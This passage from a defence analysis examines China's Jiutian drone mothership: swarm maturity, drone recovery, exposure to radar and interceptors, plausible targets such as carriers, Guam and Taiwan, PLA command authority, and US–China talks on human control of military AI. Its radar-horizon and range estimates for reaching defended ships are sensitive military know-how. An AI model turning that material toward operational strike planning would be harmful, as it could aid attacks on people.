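The best recent demonstration is of a ground-launched system called Atlas, which consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV's military channel showed its complete operation on 25 March 2026. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first full demonstration of the system. Launching drones from a truck is much easier than launching them from the Jiutian, because they start in dense air from a stationary launcher. Atlas is evidence that China has a swarm system that works, at least in a staged demonstration, but it doesn't address the problem of releasing drones at high altitude.

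Liang also reports an unusually frank assessment from a research institute of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group. The institute warned in September 2026 that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and it proposed five tests of a swarm:

| Test | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says is unfinished |
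|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of a single type reorganise after losses, jamming or broken links | Mixed swarms under the same pressure |
| Situational awareness | Drones combine their sensor data to find and locate targets | Small targets against cluttered backgrounds |
| Planning and decisions | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks | New tactics against an enemy that adapts |
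| Carrying out missions | Rapid launch, reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment | Coordination between air, ground and sea vehicles, and between services |
| Learning | Swarms improve through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

CETC has an interest in promoting Chinese swarms, so its list of achievements deserves some scepticism. Its admissions are more persuasive because they run against that interest. CETC admits that China's strength lies in swarms of identical drones, and that mixed swarms will become viable only after further breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and networking. This is the admission most relevant to the Jiutian, whose module has "heterogeneous" in its name. CETC's warning covers combinations of aircraft, vehicles and boats, and mixing two or three types of flying drone is easier. Even so, a first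 operational load would more likely be one type, or a few types that each do their own job with little coordination.

Liu Fan and Liu Han (2026) are more pessimistic in *无人机母机*, an article on foreign motherships for the PLA's newspaper, the PLA Daily. They say that no country has solved the control of large autonomous swarms under heavy jamming. They name communications, real-time task allocation and swarm-level decisions as the bottlenecks, and warn that swarms could go out of control or hit friendly forces. But CETC says China has "fully mastered" task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms. Both claims could be true if CETC means tests without a determined opponent, a condition it also attaches to its list of unfinished work. A swarm that divides up its targets well on a test range may fail to do so when jamming leaves it barely able to communicate.

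Before its final dive, a loitering munition with a good link could send its operator a picture and wait for approval. If jamming cut the link, it would have to continue alone, return to a safe area or crash harmlessly. No public source says which of these the Jiutian's drones would do, or what sensors and warheads they would carry.

### Recovering the drones

The PLA Daily article defines a mothership as an aircraft that can carry, release, control and recover other drones. The Jiutian may not meet that definition, because Sun and Cai describe only the release of drones, and no public source mentions equipment for catching them.

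Recovering a drone in the air is much harder than releasing one, because two aircraft have to meet and connect in turbulent air. The American Gremlins programme spent years trying to do this with the X-61, a jet drone of about 680 kg, and a C-130 transport that trailed a docking device on a cable. In October 2020 the drones tried to connect nine times and failed each time. A year later the C-130 caught one X-61, though the programme had aimed to recover four within half an hour. The PLA Daily article notes that the single success came in close to ideal conditions, and it calls airborne recovery the hardest technical problem for motherships. It also credits the American MQ-20 Avenger drone with demonstrating release, recovery and redeployment, but gives no date or number of drones. It still concludes that no recovery system is reliable enough for combat.

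Recovering the smaller drones to the Jiutian would bring little benefit if they were cheap loitering munitions. It would make more sense for reconnaissance or jamming drones with expensive sensors, but those could land by parachute if friendly troops or ships were near enough to collect them. Otherwise, the Jiutian would need a capture device and space to stow the drones again in a fuselage module only 1.5 metres wide. The most likely design is therefore a one-way release, with surviving drones landing elsewhere or being abandoned.

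## Military uses, vulnerability and the US–China arms race

The Jiutian's small drones are only useful if it can release them close enough to a worthwhile target. Wang Yanan, chief editor of the Chinese magazine Aerospace Knowledge, thinks it could. He told Zhao that the aircraft could patrol for long periods beyond the reach of an enemy's air defences, find ships with its radar and fire anti-ship cruise missiles at them. It could also release many small drones to overwhelm the defences.

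TWZ also expects the aircraft to be most useful against ships, island outposts and other scattered targets. It probably overstates the case when it says that even the most modern warships have no real ability to defend themselves against so many drones at once. American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down Houthi drones and missiles for more than a year from late 2023 without being hit. But those attacks were much smaller. One of the largest, in January 2024, involved 18 drones and three missiles. A typical American destroyer has 96 launch cells, some filled with land-attack missiles, so a hundred drones arriving together could use up a large share of its interceptors.

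Even small warheads could then wreck the ship's radars and leave it open to heavier weapons. State television depicted this kind of attack in the concept video of May 2025. The Aviationist describes several Jiutians releasing hundreds of drones, which coordinate to overwhelm American aircraft carriers and their escorts and clear the way for ballistic and cruise missiles. The animation shows how someone in Chinese state media imagines the aircraft in a war, not the results of a test. The Aviationist attributes the video to CCTV-14, the broadcaster's children's channel, so the channel number may be a mistake.

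### Flying above air defences

Wang claims that the Jiutian could stay outside the reach of air defences. A more popular claim is that it could fly over them. The Aviationist quotes the X account China Perspective, which claims that an altitude of 15 km puts the aircraft above "pretty much all air defense systems". *Jiu Tian*, an assessment by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, makes a similar claim about the missiles of Japan's air force. Bunn's *China unveils world first aerial aircraft carrier* (2025), for the British broadcaster GB News, reported questions about this ability.

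The commonly published ceilings of interceptors in the region settle the matter:

| Interceptor | Some of its operators | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (shoulder-fired) | US, Taiwan | under 4 km |
| SM-2 | US and Japanese warships | 20 km or more |
| Patriot PAC-2 | US, Japan, Taiwan | 24 km |
| SM-6 | US warships | over 30 km |
| Sky Bow III | Taiwan | 45 km |

The exact altitude limits are secret, but the margins are wide. The Jiutian could fly above the reach of guns, shoulder-fired missiles and some medium-range systems, but not the long-range missiles that defend carriers and major bases. These include the Patriot, the Japanese air force's main long-range air-defence missile, so Grey Dynamics is wrong about Japan. Its claim would have been doubtful even in 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at more than 20 km.

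Modern fighters also threaten the Jiutian because they can reach or approach an altitude of 15 km and fly much faster than its maximum speed of 700 km/h.

### How close the Jiutian would have to come

Flying high also makes the aircraft visible from further away. The greatest distance at which a radar has a clear line to an aircraft is roughly:

d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

Here d is in kilometres, and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the aircraft in metres. Geometry alone gives a factor of 3.57, which is the basis for the 440 km horizon mentioned earlier. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly around the Earth, which raises the factor to 4.12. For a ship's radar 20 metres above the water and a Jiutian at 15,000 metres, d is 4.12 × (4.5 + 122.5), or about 520 km.

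| Jiutian's altitude | Clear line from a ship's radar |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 km |
| 1,000 m | 150 km |
| 4,000 m | 280 km |
| 10,000 m | 430 km |
| 15,000 m | 520 km |

Even with a clear line of sight, a radar can detect an aircraft only if the radar has enough power and the aircraft reflects enough of the signal. The returning echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft that reflects a hundredth as much can get to about a third of the distance before the radar detects it. Stealth aircraft depend on this effect. Trevithick describes the Jiutian as "not a stealthy design", and weapons hanging from its eight hardpoints would make it reflect more.

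The small drones would have to cover whatever distance the Jiutian could not. A 40 kg electric drone that flew for about 40 minutes at 110 km/h, like the American Switchblade 600, would cover some 75 km. A perfect glide from 15,000 metres could add at most 120 km. The Jiutian would therefore have to come within about 200 km of the ship. By then it would have spent at least 27 minutes flying 320 km within the radar's line of sight. It would also be within range of the SM-6, which the US Navy says can reach at least 240 km.

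Petrol engines would greatly extend the drones' range. In 1998 an Aerosonde research drone weighing about 13 kg crossed the Atlantic on a few litres of fuel. A folding drone with a warhead could not fly that far, but several hundred kilometres is plausible. However, at 120 km/h, a drone would need more than three hours to cover 400 km, and a carrier steaming at 30 knots could have moved 185 km by then. The drones would need updates on its position, probably over a link that the defenders would try to jam.

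The Jiutian could also approach at low altitude, but it would burn more fuel and its drones would lose most of their gliding range. Carrier groups can counter a low approach too, using the E-2 Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that flies from American carriers. At 7,500 metres, the Hawkeye has a line of sight of nearly 400 km to an aircraft flying 100 metres above the sea.

Wang's "beyond" is therefore no more convincing than the popular "above", at least against an alert carrier group, if the Jiutian carries the small electric drones that would best fit a load of a hundred. Heavier drones with a range of 500 km would make his claim more plausible, but far fewer would fit in the module.

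### Ways around the problem

The Jiutian could instead fight at a distance with missiles. The TL-17 shown at Zhuhai would not have enough range to keep it outside a ship's defences, because published ranges for the related KD-88 are around 200 km. But four of the hardpoints can reportedly hold a tonne each, and the American JASSM-ER, a cruise missile of about that weight, can fly more than 900 km. With a comparable Chinese missile, the Jiutian could stay well outside those defences, but it would then be an ordinary missile carrier, a job China's H-6 bombers already do.

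China could also wait to use the Jiutian until its fighters and missiles had destroyed the main defences. The aircraft could then stay overhead for hours and attack targets as they appeared. This use is realistic, though much less dramatic than opening the attack on a carrier group. Even China Perspective's post assumes that the PLA has air superiority first.

The best argument for taking more risk is that no crew would die, so a commander might accept losing a Jiutian on a mission too dangerous for a bomber. How often he could do so depends on the price, which AVIC hasn't published. Liu Fan and Liu Han, the PLA Daily writers, regard cost as the first problem for any mothership. To survive, a mothership needs stealth, endurance and strong jamming equipment, all of which make it more expensive and take up space that drones could use. They put the American MQ-20 at over $10 million, and say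 that one loaded with dozens of loitering munitions would be worth as much as a light fighter. Their article covers only foreign motherships, but the argument applies at least as strongly to the Jiutian, because the MQ-20 is smaller and was designed with some stealth.

The PLA already has a better drone for defended airspace, the flying-wing GJ-11. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) describes new footage of the aircraft and Chinese announcements of its first live-fire strike and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters. It would make sense for the PLA to send aircraft like the GJ-11 in first and use the Jiutian later or further back.

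### Guam and Taiwan

In an article of 15 December 2025, Asia Times suggested that the Jiutian could bring small drones within range of Guam, the American island whose bomber base is central to plans for a Pacific war. Guam is about 3,000 km from the Chinese mainland, well beyond the range of small drones. The article treats AVIC's ferry range of 7,000 km as the aircraft's strike range. Under the same assumptions as the earlier range estimates, a Jiutian that released a four-tonne load at its farthest point and flew home would have a radius of about 2,900 km. A return trip to Guam is therefore just about possible, with no reserve fuel, and a one-way trip is easier.

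In either case, the aircraft would spend about five hours crossing the Philippine Sea, where American and allied forces would be looking for it. But the target is attractive because bombers parked without hardened shelters are vulnerable even to small drones. China has more than 3,000 such shelters, while many American and allied bases in the region, including those on Guam, have none, according to a January 2025 Hudson Institute study by Thomas Shugart and Timothy Walton cited by Asia Times.

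The article also describes war games that Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell ran for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. On the small Japanese island of Yonaguni, American units could cover one another and defeated the early drone attacks. On Mindanao in the Philippines, their airfields were about 160 km apart, and the swarms overwhelmed them one at a time. The games are good evidence that dispersing aircraft without enough local defences can backfire, but they don't show that the Jiutian could have delivered the drones.

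Asia Times' other example, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, is weaker evidence for the value of a mothership. Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers at distant bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. The attack confirmed how vulnerable parked bombers are, but it also showed that an attacker may not need a 16-tonne jet to reach them.

Chinese military writers discuss Taiwan more than any other target. According to Asia Times, Timothy Ditter and Eleanor Harvey of the research organisation CNA found that PLA exercises since 2021 had used swarms as the first wave in island landings. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and drones with a range of 500 km could reach any part of the island from trucks on the mainland. A Jiutian could send small drones in from the east, where the defenders might be less prepared, but it isn't essential for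 an attack on Taiwan. The main weakness in the military case for the aircraft is that cheaper launchers can do the job near China, while further out, where a mothership would help most, it would be most exposed.

### Whether the PLA wants it

The PLA's interest in swarms is much better documented than any interest in the Jiutian. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes PLA investment in swarming and in "sophisticated, survivable drones". The Jiutian could support swarming, but it is a poor fit for the second aim.

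The Aviationist, which thought export might be the main goal, doubts that PLA commanders would rely on the aircraft when they have so many other weapons. It also suggests that displaying the Jiutian is useful in itself, as a deterrent and as propaganda for Chinese industry. Those aims are compatible with a real military programme. An American planner who must allow for a hundred drones from an unexpected direction may spend money on defences even if China never buys the aircraft.

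Grey Dynamics concludes that the Jiutian is neither revolutionary nor mere propaganda. That seems roughly right, but the firm's account needs some care because it says the aircraft was flying in June 2025, almost six months too early.

The Jiutian is one of several Chinese experiments with drone carriers. Honrada lists it alongside the Type 076, an assault ship with a catapult for launching drones, and a ship under construction in Shanghai that may carry very large underwater drones. China has the resources to try several designs and drop those that don't work, so a prototype is only modest evidence of a plan to build a fleet.

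### Who would decide to fire

A swarm can lose much of its advantage if its operators have to wait for permission to attack, and some PLA officers are worried about such delays. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four PLA Daily articles since 30 July that argue for giving frontline commanders more freedom. In October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin wrote that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed automatically widening a unit's authority under sudden threat and narrowing it afterwards.

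In November, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the PLA's Air Force Research Institute described Delta, the Ukrainian software that shares targeting data with frontline units. Ukrainian troops who already have the authority to strike can hit targets in their assigned area without asking for approval again. The same rule would suit loitering munitions. An officer could approve an area and a type of target before the Jiutian took off, so the drones would not need a separate decision for each strike.

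Shi and Zhao would still keep major operations under central command, which would certainly include an attack on an American carrier. DroneXL reports that US analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers make decisions themselves. Inside PLA units, a party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that top-down command and politically filtered intelligence could make it harder for the PLA to adapt in combat. ISW adds that the PLA's culture discourages departures from high-level directives.

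The PLA's newspaper is more cautious about giving freedom to machines than to officers. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted PLA Daily articles asserting that human commanders have final authority over operations that use AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase, while coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. This keyword count from an official newspaper is evidence of the approved position, not of what officers believe or what software the PLA is building.

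Lim thinks the position is under strain. Xi Jinping has removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, and Lim argues that Xi hopes AI will compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. In July 2026, Xi told the PLA to "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies", according to Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026).

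The slow chain of command would matter less when the Jiutian launches its drones than at the end of their flight. Drones released 150 km from a target would take about an hour to arrive, which leaves time to consult headquarters. The difficult decisions would come in the last minute, if the target turned out to be a hospital ship or jamming cut the link.

### American programmes

The United States is also building large numbers of drones with China in mind, but its best-known programmes differ from the Jiutian in purpose:

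| Programme | Purpose | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, announced August 2023 | Field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 to offset China's numbers | Hundreds delivered by the deadline; work passed to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| "Hellscape", made public June 2024 | Fill the Taiwan Strait with drones to delay an invasion | A war plan that several purchases could support |
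| Collaborative combat aircraft, first two designs chosen April 2024 | Jet drones that fly with crewed fighters | Both prototypes flying; production decision planned for the 2026 fiscal year |

Hellscape relies on drones that are already near the strait, so it has little need for a mothership. Trevithick reported in 2024 that the US was helping Taiwan prepare for Hellscape. The collaborative combat aircraft have a role more like the GJ-11's, alongside Chinese fighters, than the Jiutian's.

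The US has no known equivalent of the Jiutian in size and purpose, but it is ahead of China in demonstrated air launches of drones. Besides the Perdix and Gremlins tests, the American companies General Atomics and AeroVironment launched Switchblade 600s from an MQ-9A Reaper in July 2025, though a Reaper can carry only a few of them.

No US decision is publicly known to be a response to the Jiutian. All three programmes in the table began before the aircraft appeared in November 2024. Replicator's successor came later but took over an existing task. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July 2025 memo ordering faster drone purchases cited the millions of cheap drones that adversaries produce each year, not motherships. Grey Dynamics argues that the Jiutian's concept "forces a systemic response" from American industry but names none. So far, the Jiutian looks more like a product of US–China competition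 in military drones than a cause of it.

### The November 2026 talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Two years earlier, the White House had confirmed in writing that Xi and President Biden agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

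The missing text matters for an aircraft like the Jiutian because an "involved" operator might approve every drone's final dive, or might approve a single release of a hundred drones and leave the rest to their software.
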